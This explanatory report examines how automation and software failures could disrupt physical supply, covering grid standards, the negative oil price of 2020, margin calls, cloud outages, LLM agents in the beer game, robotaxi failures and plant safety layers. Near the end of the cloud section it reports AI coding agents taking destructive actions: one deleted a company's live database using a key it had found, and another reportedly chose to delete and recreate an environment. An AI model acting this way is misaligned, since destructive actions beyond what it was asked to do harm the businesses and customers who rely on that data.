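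FERC's order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the largest Virginia event, gave NERC until 31 December to file mandatory standards. The proposed standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026).

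That threshold could exclude much of the load that caused the problem in July 2024. The 1,500 megawatts lost then came from 60 connection points, an average of 25 megawatts each. A large campus can have several connection points, so the rules' effect will depend on whether the threshold applies to each point or to the whole campus.

PJM expected the first group of standards to omit minimum requirements for riding through voltage and frequency disturbances. NERC plans to add those requirements in 2027. In September PJM (2026) proposed its own requirement that large loads stay connected through faults that the grid clears normally. This would also apply to existing sites, with a transition plan for changing their settings. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both organisations submitted proposals to FERC in November.

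## Can turmoil in commodity futures cut physical supply?

Oil wells, smelters and ranches react to prices more slowly than batteries and car chargers do. Their owners often take those prices from futures markets, where programs place many of the orders. The clearest case of turmoil in these markets cutting physical output came after the US oil price fell below zero in April 2020. The cuts caused no shortage because the world had too much oil at the time.

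In a futures contract, two traders agree now on the price of a commodity that one will deliver to the other at a later date. A contract for West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main US oil benchmark, covers 1,000 barrels delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma, where many pipelines and tank farms meet. Few traders want the oil itself. Only about 1% of contracts end in delivery, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices below zero* (2020). For the rest, traders cancel their obligations before expiry by making the opposite trade.

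Oil producers sell futures to fix the price of their output in advance, which is called hedging. If the price then falls, the gain on the futures makes up for the lower income from the oil, and if it rises, the loss on the futures cancels the extra income.

Storage ties futures prices to the price of oil today. Suppose oil costs $20 a barrel now, the futures price for delivery in six months is $30, and financing and storing a barrel until then costs $5. A trader can buy oil, sell a futures contract, store the oil until delivery and earn $5 a barrel whatever happens to the price. As more traders do this, they push today's price up and the futures price down until the gap is close to $5. In general, this trade keeps the futures price *F* from rising much above *S* + *c*, where *S* is today's price and *c* is the cost of financing and storing a barrel until delivery.

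*Black to Negative* (2020) describes how *c* rises sharply when tanks are nearly full, and how the price for early delivery can then drop below zero. It also notes that oil has no independent price for immediate sale. Buyers and sellers rely on benchmarks from price-reporting agencies or the futures market itself, so a distorted futures price can directly distort the prices of physical sales.

### Oil below zero

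In the spring of 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic cut world oil consumption by roughly a fifth. Cushing's tanks were 76% full, and companies may already have leased much of the remaining space. The contract for May delivery was due to expire on 21 April. At the start of trading for 20 April, traders still held contracts for 108.6 million barrels, about six times the empty space at Cushing. One holder was the Bank of China, which had bought futures to cover an oil-linked product it sold to small investors, according to *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* (2026).

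The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the day in its *Interim Staff Report* (2020). The contract opened at $17.73 a barrel, fell below zero at 2:08 p.m. and reached −$39.55 twenty minutes later. The exchange calculated the official closing price, −$37.63, from trades between 2:28 and 2:30 in which traders swapped May oil for June oil. In those two minutes, traders placed, changed or cancelled orders for this swap 294 times, compared with 17,645 in the same two minutes a week earlier. The price was above zero again by that evening.

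June oil closed at about $20 that day, so anyone with an empty tank at Cushing could have collected $37.63 for taking a barrel, sold it for June delivery, and gained about $58 in total. But hardly anyone had an empty tank, so most traders had good reason to sell their contracts before the oil arrived, and together they drove the price far below what oil was worth elsewhere.

The CFTC's staff did not identify a root cause of the fall. Dan Berkovitz, one of the agency's commissioners, called their report "incomplete and inadequate" in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* (2020). In *When Benchmarks Fail*, Gilje, Ready and colleagues (2026) blame unusually large positions held by financial traders who could not take delivery. No investigation has attributed the fall to AI.

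Negative prices spread to sales of physical oil, although the EIA expected a week later that they would stay mostly within the financial market. *The Day that WTI Died* (Gilje, Ready and colleagues, 2020) found that 80 grades of crude sold for an average of −$44 on 20 April, many of them in places with plenty of storage. Most American oil contracts pay the average of a benchmark price over the calendar month, so the closing price at Cushing affected what producers a thousand miles away were paid. If a buyer averages 21 trading days, a fall from $18 to −$37.63 on one of them lowers the month's price by about $2.65 a barrel, compared with an average price of only $9.64 for North Dakota's oil that April.

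Gilje and colleagues used records from 109,680 wells to find out whether this affected production. They compared North Dakota, where contracts follow WTI, with Alberta and California, where they don't. The table shows the oil price in each place in dollars per barrel.

| | North Dakota | Alberta | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2020 | 8.98 | 8.33 | 18.84 |
| 20 April 2020 | −37.63 | 10.22 | 16.40 |
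| 1 May 2020 | 22.28 | 17.39 | 20.31 |
| Average for May | 29.55 | 26.31 | 29.21 |

Low prices alone do not explain why producers closed wells. In North Dakota, they closed 16.4% of wells in April and 26.5% in May, even though the price had more than doubled by then. The change in this share from the previous year was about the same in North Dakota and Alberta in April, but about 13 percentage points larger in North Dakota in May.

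The timing suggests that producers feared a repeat. Oil sold from 1 May onwards would earn the average price for May, which included the next contract's expiry on the 19th. Daily data on oil flows aren't public, but many oil wells also produce natural gas, and pipeline companies publish its flow. In states where most gas comes from oil wells, that flow fell by about 5% between 30 April and 1 May. It started to recover on 20 May, the day after the contract expired without trouble. The benchmark therefore took 11 days to affect production, and the effect began to fade less than three weeks later.

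Most of the fall in American output that month had other causes. US production dropped by 1.99 million barrels a day in May, or 16.6%, according to Hart Energy, and North Dakota's by 353,000, or 29.1%. The EIA attributed North Dakota's decline mainly to low prices. If the extra 13 percentage points applied to barrels as well as wells, fear of the benchmark would account for about 155,000 barrels a day, a little under half of the state's decline and 8% of the country's. This estimate is rough because wells differ greatly in size. Refineries were using about 4 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, so they could easily do without this oil.

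### Can a false price mislead for years?

Producers in North Dakota knew that the price was wrong, but cut output because their contracts tied them to it. A distorted price could do more lasting damage if companies believed it. Sockin and Xiong (2015), in *Informational Frictions and Commodity Markets*, modeled mathematically how this might happen. A manufacturer can't observe the whole world economy, so it uses the price of copper or oil to judge demand. When financial traders push up the futures price, the manufacturer can't tell whether the rise comes from their buying or from real economic growth. It may conclude that demand is strong and buy more of the commodity despite the higher price, which then supports the distorted price. If the growth isn't real, the manufacturer ends up with stock or capacity it can't use.

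The strongest evidence that companies are misled comes from *The Economic Impact of Index Investing* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Sovich, 2019). From about 2004, investors put large sums into funds that track a commodity price index by buying futures, regardless of the news. Afterwards, companies that used commodities in the index had 6% higher costs and 40% lower profits. Gocek (2020), in *The Economic Impact of Index Investing (Summary)*, explains that managers with poorer price information made worse decisions about how much capacity to build.

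This argument depends on index funds having distorted prices, and economists have struggled to show that they did. Irwin and Sanders (2012), in *Testing the Masters Hypothesis in commodity futures markets*, tested the popular claim that the funds drove the price spike of 2007–08. Across 19 markets, they found very little evidence that the funds' positions influenced returns or volatility. For oil, Hamilton and Wu (2015), in *Effects of index-fund investing on commodity futures prices*, reproduced an earlier result that seemed to show an effect. The relationship fitted the original data but predicted prices poorly outside it, which suggests that much of the fit was due to chance.

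If Irwin and Sanders are right, something else has to explain the lower profits. It might be China's growth, which raised the prices of many commodities in the same years and may have hurt users of indexed commodities more than users of others. But a price distortion too small to detect in noisy data could still mislead a company that bases a large investment on that price. Much of this argument doesn't apply to the North Dakota study, because everyone agrees that −$37.63 was out of line with prices elsewhere, and the researchers could compare producers who were tied to that price with producers who weren't. However, the study covers only a few weeks, so it can't show whether steady buying by funds misleads companies for years.

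### When a hedge needs cash

A hedge can drain a producer's cash even when it works as intended. Suppose a gas producer sells next year's output of 1 million megawatt-hours through futures at €50 per megawatt-hour, for a total of €50 million. The price then doubles to €100. The producer has now lost €50 million on the futures, and the clearing house, which guarantees the trades, issues a margin call, demanding that sum in cash, usually by the next day. When the producer sells its gas, it receives €100 million, which leaves the €50 million it expected after subtracting the loss. But it had to find a full year's revenue in cash months before selling any gas.

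The clearing house also holds a deposit against future losses, and raises it when prices become volatile. If the deposit was 10% of the contracts' value at first, the producer paid €5 million. In September 2022 the ICE exchange was charging up to 79% on Dutch gas futures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe energy crisis may deepen with looming liquidity crunch* (2022). At that rate the deposit would be €79 million, and the producer would have €129 million tied up, more than two and a half years' revenue. If it can't pay, the clearing house closes its position. The producer has then taken the loss and no longer has a hedge, so it would lose money again if the price later fell.

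A cash shortage can cut physical supply if a producer can't pay for fuel or repairs, or if a supplier can't buy gas for the winter. In California in March 2001, small generators stopped running after the utilities failed to pay them. No margin calls were involved, but the case shows that financial trouble can take working plants offline within months.

Europe came close to testing this in 2022, when Russia cut its gas deliveries and prices soared. The Norwegian company Equinor estimated that European energy companies needed at least €1.5 trillion to cover their exposure. A policymaker at the European Central Bank put worst-case losses at €25–30 billion. The two figures measure different things, since a hedger that can wait gets back most of the money it pays in a margin call. Traders warned of supply disruptions and bankruptcies, while regulators considered the risk small.

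Governments intervened before the question was settled. Germany provided emergency funds for the power companies Uniper and LEAG, as Energy Central's *Preventing a Lehman Brothers Crisis in European Energy* reports. In September 2022 Finland offered its power companies up to €10 billion in loans and guarantees, and Sweden offered 250 billion kronor. There is no documented case of a European power station or gas field shutting down that year because its owner couldn't meet a margin call. Public credit may be the reason, so the lack of documented shutdowns doesn't show that the danger was small. High prices also gave operators a strong incentive to keep plants running, even if the owner went bankrupt.

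Companies could reduce their margin calls by trading privately with each other, without a clearing house. In the ECB study *Financial stability risks from energy derivatives markets*, Furtuna, Grassi and colleagues (2022) warn that such strategies can replace the shortage of cash with credit risk. A company that has not had to make daily margin payments may owe its trading partner a very large sum when it fails.

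Private trades of this kind helped cause the nickel crisis of March 2022. Several companies had sold nickel futures, ostensibly as hedges, both on the London Metal Exchange (LME) and privately. The largest seller was Tsingshan, a Chinese producer whose nickel was mostly of a type the exchange didn't accept for delivery, so it couldn't settle its contracts from its own output when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up the price. According to Recycling Today's *LME nickel report finds outsized positions involved*, some of the biggest sellers started to miss margin payments on their private trades on 7 March. A seller that can't pay has to buy its contracts back, which raises the price and increases the margin calls on other sellers.

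Nickel rose from about $29,000 a tonne on 4 March to more than $100,000 on the 8th, and the LME stopped trading until the 16th, Mining Technology reported. The LME also cancelled $3.9 billion of trades, according to City A.M.'s *Long-awaited report delivers damning verdict on LME nickel chaos*. LME Group (2023) accepted an independent review's finding that private trades had played a significant role, and noted that its control over them was limited.

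For just over a week, producers and steelmakers had no reliable exchange price for nickel and couldn't make new hedges on the LME. Nobody has traced a fall in nickel output to the halt, and world mine production rose in 2022 as Indonesia expanded. A few days of delayed deliveries might not show up in an annual total, but a large, lasting loss of supply would.

### Ranchers and fast traders

Turmoil in futures could also cut supply, though much more slowly, by driving hedgers out of the market. A rancher who buys calves in autumn may sell futures so that a price fall before spring doesn't wipe out the profit. If futures prices jump for no apparent reason, the hedge brings unexpected margin calls and may stop tracking the price of real cattle. If the rancher then stops hedging and carries the risk alone, a bank may lend less, and the rancher may keep a smaller herd.

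US ranchers complained of such jumps in 2015 and 2016. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association (NCBA) blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Another group, R-CALF USA, blamed the big meat packers, according to Perishable News' *Fast Traders, Meat Packers Scrutinized For US Cattle Market Swings* (2016). The exchange's owner, CME Group, denied that fast traders were responsible and pointed to changes in the livestock industry. Drovers' *CME Says Cattle Market May Be Broken as Volatility Soars* reports that the company nevertheless limited how many order messages traders could send per trade. The NCBA had also asked for a one-second delay in trading and for the release of detailed records, which could have helped settle the dispute.

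Some ranchers did hedge less, according to Country Guide's *CME plans no more changes to cattle contract for now*, although a CME official later said that hedgers' share of the market had risen. The US herd still grew every year from 2014 to 2019, which fits the normal recovery after a drought and high prices. The turmoil could still have slowed that growth. More than two years pass between breeding a cow and selling the beef, so a loss of confidence among ranchers would take that long to affect the supply in shops, and many other things would have changed by then.

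The programs in this dispute were conventional. Cattle futures are still prone to sudden moves. In January 2026, after rumours about animal disease, one contract fell by the maximum the exchange allows in a day, according to CME Group's *Cattle futures faced volatility amid headline risk* (2026).

### AI agents as futures traders

AI agents have started to gain direct access to financial markets. In October, Bulusu (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that the broker's customers could let an AI system watch the news, compare it with written instructions and submit orders without the customer approving each trade. That month, the CFTC scheduled a public forum on autonomous agents in US derivatives markets, which include futures (EconoTimes, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum*, 2026).

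Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). There are still no measurements of how AI agents affect commodity prices, let alone wells or herds.

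The Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad reported in June 2026 that liquidity in the oil market, the ease of trading without moving the price, had fallen at a record pace. It attributed the fall to extreme volatility and investors' unease over President Trump's posts about the war on Iran. When few traders are willing to take the other side, a modest number of software agents that misread the same post could move the price a long way. The April 2020 case suggests that the damage would depend on timing, because a false price in the morning matters little to an oil producer if it has disappeared by the time the exchange calculates the closing price.

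### What keeps the damage on paper

Exchanges can pause trading to give people time to think. On 20 April 2020, the exchange for WTI crude oil futures automatically halted the May contract for two minutes whenever its price had moved too far within an hour. It did so more than 30 times, but the price kept falling because traders lacked storage for the oil, and the pauses couldn't fix that.

Daily price limits, which the LME introduced after the nickel crisis, give companies more time. Under a 15% limit, a price needs five trading days to double, so the gas producer in the example would have a week to arrange a loan. But while the price is stuck at the limit, a trader who wants to get out may find nobody to trade with, and the loss keeps growing. Ranchers who use the market to hedge have to wait too.

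Stockpiles and long-term contracts keep goods moving while a market is closed or in disorder. A steelmaker with a month's supply of nickel can keep working through an eight-day trading halt. Spare storage protects producers during a glut. Between 20 April and the end of May 2020, companies moved 12 million barrels out of Cushing and stored them elsewhere. Physical contracts are a weaker defence if their prices track the futures price, as North Dakota's did. Oil buyers and producers could fix this themselves by leaving a contract's last trading days out of the monthly average.

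Public credit works for margin calls because a hedger can repay the loan once it has sold its gas. It can't rescue a company with losses that later sales won't recover. Uniper had promised customers gas at fixed prices and had to replace the missing Russian supply at much higher prices, so emergency loans were not enough. Germany nationalised the company at the end of 2022, and it kept supplying gas.

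## Can failures in ordering, cloud and fleet software stop goods and transport?

Ports, airlines and factories have stopped work after losing the software their staff use to see what to load, fly or build next. Of four of the best-known stoppages, three began with cyberattacks and one with a faulty update. None involved AI or agents reacting to each other, but a port or factory that loses a digital service faces much the same problem whatever the cause.

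### Working equipment, missing records

On 27 June 2017, malware that had spread through Ukrainian accounting software wiped computers at Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity. Its ships and cranes still worked, but 17 of its 76 port terminals had lost the records of what each container held and where it was going, and trucks queued outside closed gates. Staff took bookings over WhatsApp and private email and tracked containers on paper. Maersk's chairman later said the company had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and volumes had fallen by only 20% in the meantime.

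Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, stopped its pumps on 7 May 2021 after criminals encrypted files on its office network. Investigators found no sign that the intruders had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company feared that they might. According to press reports, it also couldn't bill customers for the fuel. Staff ran a few stretches by hand until the restart on 12 May. More than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

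The security company CrowdStrike released the faulty update on 19 July 2024, and it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't restart to receive a correction, so staff had to delete the bad file from them one by one. Some airports issued handwritten boarding passes. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with the changes. CPO Magazine reports that Delta claims to have lost $500 million, mostly because it had to reset some 40,000 servers by hand.

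Jaguar Land Rover had the longest stoppage. It shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, and its British factories, which normally build about 1,000 cars a day, stopped production for about five weeks. Dealers could register some cars by hand, but the assembly lines could not be run manually, because thousands of parts have to arrive in the right order for each car. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations.

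Maersk kept most of its cargo moving because its employees knew the work well enough to improvise. A company that hands its ordering and scheduling to software agents may gradually lose the employees who could improvise if the software failed.

### How a 10% rise grows

Ordering can also disrupt physical work even when every computer is running. Suppose a retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Each stage replaces what it sold that week and keeps one week's sales in stock. Customers have been buying 100 cases a week and then start buying 110.

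| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The retailer orders 110 cases to replace its sales and 10 more to enlarge its stock. The wholesaler sees orders rise by 20, although sales rose by only 10, and makes the same adjustment. By the time the orders reach the factory, the 10% rise in sales has made production jump by 160%, and production then stops for a week. This amplification is called the bullwhip effect. If each stage holds *L* weeks of sales, it multiplies a change in demand by 1 + *L*, so the four stages multiply it by (1 + *L*)⁴. If each stage held two weeks of stock, production would jump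 by 810%.

Real supply chains are slower, which makes the swings last longer. In 2020 carmakers cancelled orders for computer chips when the pandemic began, and chip makers sold the capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered, the carmakers couldn't get enough chips. A fire at a Japanese chip plant and a winter storm in Texas made the shortage worse. The research firm S&P Global Mobility estimated that carmakers built about 9.5 million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of the shortage. People made the ordering decisions, and AI agents played no known part.

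### Language models in the beer game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the "beer game", in which four players each run one stage of a supply chain. The players can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks to arrive. The players try to keep the total cost of unsold stock and late deliveries low.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with language-model agents and ran each 25-week game 30 times. They compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Older models' costs were about twice the students'. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower.

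The averages hide some very bad games. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644, although customers bought the same amounts in every run. To separate the causes, the researchers split the variation in an order *q* into two parts, where *D* is customer demand:

Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)].

The first part of the variation in orders comes from changes in demand, and the second from agents that order differently in the same situation. When customers bought exactly four cases every week, the first part was zero, yet orders still varied from run to run. This variation was small at the retailer and larger further up the chain, and it grew as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 100 times and taking its most common answer didn't help, because the model kept making the same mistakes, such as overreacting to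 late orders or failing to count goods already on the way.

Sharing information helped, but adding more sometimes made results worse. A central agent that could see the whole chain told the others what customers were buying that week, which cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. When it added five weeks of history and an analysis, the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. Inventory data often strengthened the swings. Among people, sharing inventory data reduces the bullwhip effect but doesn't eliminate it, according to a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue that *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats with language models. The central agent only passed on information, so the results don't show how well a central planner would do if it placed all the orders itself.

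Training one shared model on the experience of all four stages, then giving each stage its own copy, worked better. It cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. Training a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs made orders only slightly steadier. This arrangement is closer to a real supply chain, where the stages belong to different companies that rarely share their costs. A simpler safeguard is to cap what each agent can spend, which cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25% without any training.

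Another beer-game study, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), also found that language-model agents order short-sightedly and produce the bullwhip effect, though their decisions were steadier than people's. Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, since capability mattered more than any other factor in the first study. Both studies were simulations. In a real company, a purchasing manager would have days or weeks to question a strange order, unless the company had removed that check.

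### Robotaxis in a power cut

A fire at a substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its driverless, AI-controlled cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

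The cars coped for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that at about five o'clock requests began to arrive faster than the remote staff could answer them. Such a backlog can grow quickly. For example, ten people who each take half a minute per request can answer 20 a minute. At 19 requests a minute the delays are manageable, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute, and after 20 minutes a newly stopped car has to wait five minutes. Each cautious request was sensible, but together the requests overloaded the remote staff, which makes this an emergent failure. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the driving software.

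Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they couldn't proceed without help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

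The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that one call spent 53 minutes on hold.

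The cars relied on working traffic lights, power at their depots and mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the mobile networks also failed that weekend. The crews dealing with the power failure in turn relied on clear streets. Nobody has shown that the cars prolonged the blackout, but hundreds of them stopping after an earthquake could do more damage. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often.

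### One decision for a whole fleet

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). There was no outside emergency, and police blamed a "system failure". Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck in cars on overpasses and elevated roads for up to two hours, but police said nobody was hurt. A hundred human drivers would not all have stopped at once. The police explanation doesn't establish whether the fault was in the AI that drives the cars or in conventional software.

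China then suspended new licences for driverless cars, including those of Baidu's competitors, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported.

A company can also suspend part of its fleet's service on purpose. California's vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo extended the pause to its other markets while it reviewed the software's performance (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). It had been using freeways in five areas, from Miami to the San Francisco Bay (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), and it continued to offer rides on city streets.

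Such a pause helps keep the harm from spreading, because every car that runs the same software probably has the same flaw. If most of a city's taxis, buses and delivery vans used that software, a pause would be much more disruptive. The city would have to choose between keeping vehicles with a known hazard on the road and going without them for a day.

### Automatic programs and AI agents in the cloud

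The clearest case of interacting programs delaying goods involved no AI, as far as the published account shows. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses one program to plan the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database and three copies of another to apply the plans. Late on 19 October 2025, one copy fell far behind while applying an old plan. A second copy applied a newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second copy deleted. This left the database without any address in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and staff had to repair the records by hand, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

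AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but services that depended on the database had problems until the following afternoon. Amazon's own parcel network runs on AWS. Some parcels arrived late, and GeekWire quotes a worker who spent ten hours waiting for the system to come back. United Airlines delayed about 47 flights, roughly 1% of its schedule, according to AltexSoft's *Delta and United Airlines Flights Impacted by AWS Outage*.

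AI agents with access to live cloud systems have caused smaller failures, though Amazon disputes the best-known example. In December 2025 an AWS cost-tracking tool went down in one region. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames an employee who set the access permissions wrongly, and says that no customer asked about the interruption. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can delete only what its permissions allow. The cost-tracking tool had no connection to physical work.

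Amazon's online shop failed several times in March 2026, and in one outage customers couldn't check out for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Internal documents at first mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes", but staff later removed the reference, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon says AI contributed to only one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. A shop that can't take orders eventually ships fewer goods, but none of these accounts mentions idle warehouses or trucks.

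In April 2026, an AI agent disrupted physical work on a small scale. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that it guessed held only test data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this erased the company's live database in nine seconds. Heise's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the agent had found an access key that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. PocketOS had not realised that the key also allowed deletions.

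The rental cars were still in their parking spaces, but staff couldn't match arriving customers with their bookings, TechRound reports. PocketOS used a three-month-old copy of its data and reconstructed newer bookings from emails, payment records and calendars. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, until the cloud provider, Railway, recovered the data from a separate backup. One agent acting alone caused the disruption, so it wasn't an emergent failure. Railway already delayed most deletions so that customers could reverse them, but the agent had used an older command without that delay. Railway has since added the delay to that command.

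## What stops a wrong command from damaging a plant or a grid?

Unlike PocketOS's bookings, a burst reactor can't be restored from a backup. Plants that handle dangerous chemicals put several barriers between a command and an accident, and power grids have automatic equipment that disconnects lines, generators or customers within seconds. Most of these devices measure pressure, temperature, current or frequency directly, so they respond the same way whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent gave the command. The accidents that exposed their weaknesses involved conventional software, human decisions and poor maintenance, not AI.

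### One command in a chemical plant

Suppose a reactor combines two liquids in a reaction that gives off heat. The reactor normally peaks at about 158°C each day, and above 190°C the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. An optimiser, a program that looks for the most profitable settings, wrongly calculates that the plant would earn more at 185°C and sends that target to the ordinary controller.

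The controller should reject the target, because engineers set it to accept nothing above 165°C. But suppose someone raised the limit for a trial last month and forgot to lower it. The controller then accepts the target and reduces the cooling, and the reactor warms up.

An alarm sounds at 168°C, and the operator has a few minutes to find the problem and stop the feed. According to guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred.

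The safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own three thermometers, and when two of them read above 175°C, it cuts off the compressed air that holds the feed valve open. A spring then closes the valve. The valve also closes if the air supply is lost by accident, so this failure stops the plant instead of leaving it unprotected.

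If the valve sticks, the pressure keeps rising. At 8 bar a pressure switch cuts power to the feed pump, so the pump stops even if the optimiser keeps requesting more feed. This is a hardwired interlock, a physical circuit or mechanism that makes a dangerous action impossible whatever the software commands.

The liquid already in the reactor may continue to react. If the pressure reaches 10 bar, it pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, and the gas escapes into equipment that neutralises it. The valve needs no power, sensor or program, but it has to be large enough for the reaction.

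Chemical engineers also count process design, leak containment and emergency response as layers of protection. According to a presentation from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), each layer must be independent of the others. If the operator fails one time in ten and the safety system independently fails one time in 200, both fail together one time in 2,000. But if the alarm and the safety system relied on the same broken thermometer, neither would respond.

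### Integrity levels and the safety margin

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to refineries, chemical works and similar plants. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group, explains why plants that follow IEC 61511 normally keep the safety system separate from the control system. Separation makes a fault in one system less likely to disable the other. Engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. It also makes the safety system easier to check and harder for an intruder to reach.

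Safety calculations assume that a plant's ordinary controller has limited reliability. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) doesn't let a plant claim that this controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. HSE treats a controller failure as something that could start an accident, and it doesn't count the controller as protection against one.

Engineers rate a safety system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. The standards divide these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, which The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out as follows.

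| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

If the plant needs its safety system *d* times a year and the system fails with probability *p* each time, the average number of accidents a year is *dp*, ignoring any later layers. A system that fails on 0.5% of demands belongs to level 2. It allows an average of one accident every 2,000 years if the plant needs it once in ten years, but one every 200 years if the plant needs it every year.

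An optimiser can cause this change by running the plant slightly closer to its limits. Suppose the reactor's highest temperature each day follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5°C. If the average peak is 157.7°C, the temperature reaches 175°C about once in ten years. Raising the average by 3.4°C makes this happen about once a year. That tenfold increase uses up nine-tenths of the safety margin, even though the safety system itself is unchanged.

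A good optimiser can avoid this by keeping the process steadier. If it reduces the standard deviation from 5°C to 4°C, the average can rise by about 3.5°C with no increase in demands. An optimiser is dangerous if it raises the average to get more output without making the process steadier, or if it keeps the process steadier only in ordinary conditions.

A safety system that has to act more often also needs testing more often. As a rule of thumb, HSE advises testing it about ten times as often as the plant is likely to need it. A yearly test is enough for a system that acts once a decade, but one that acts every year needs a test about every five weeks. A plant that installs an optimiser but keeps its old testing schedule may be relying on an outdated failure probability.

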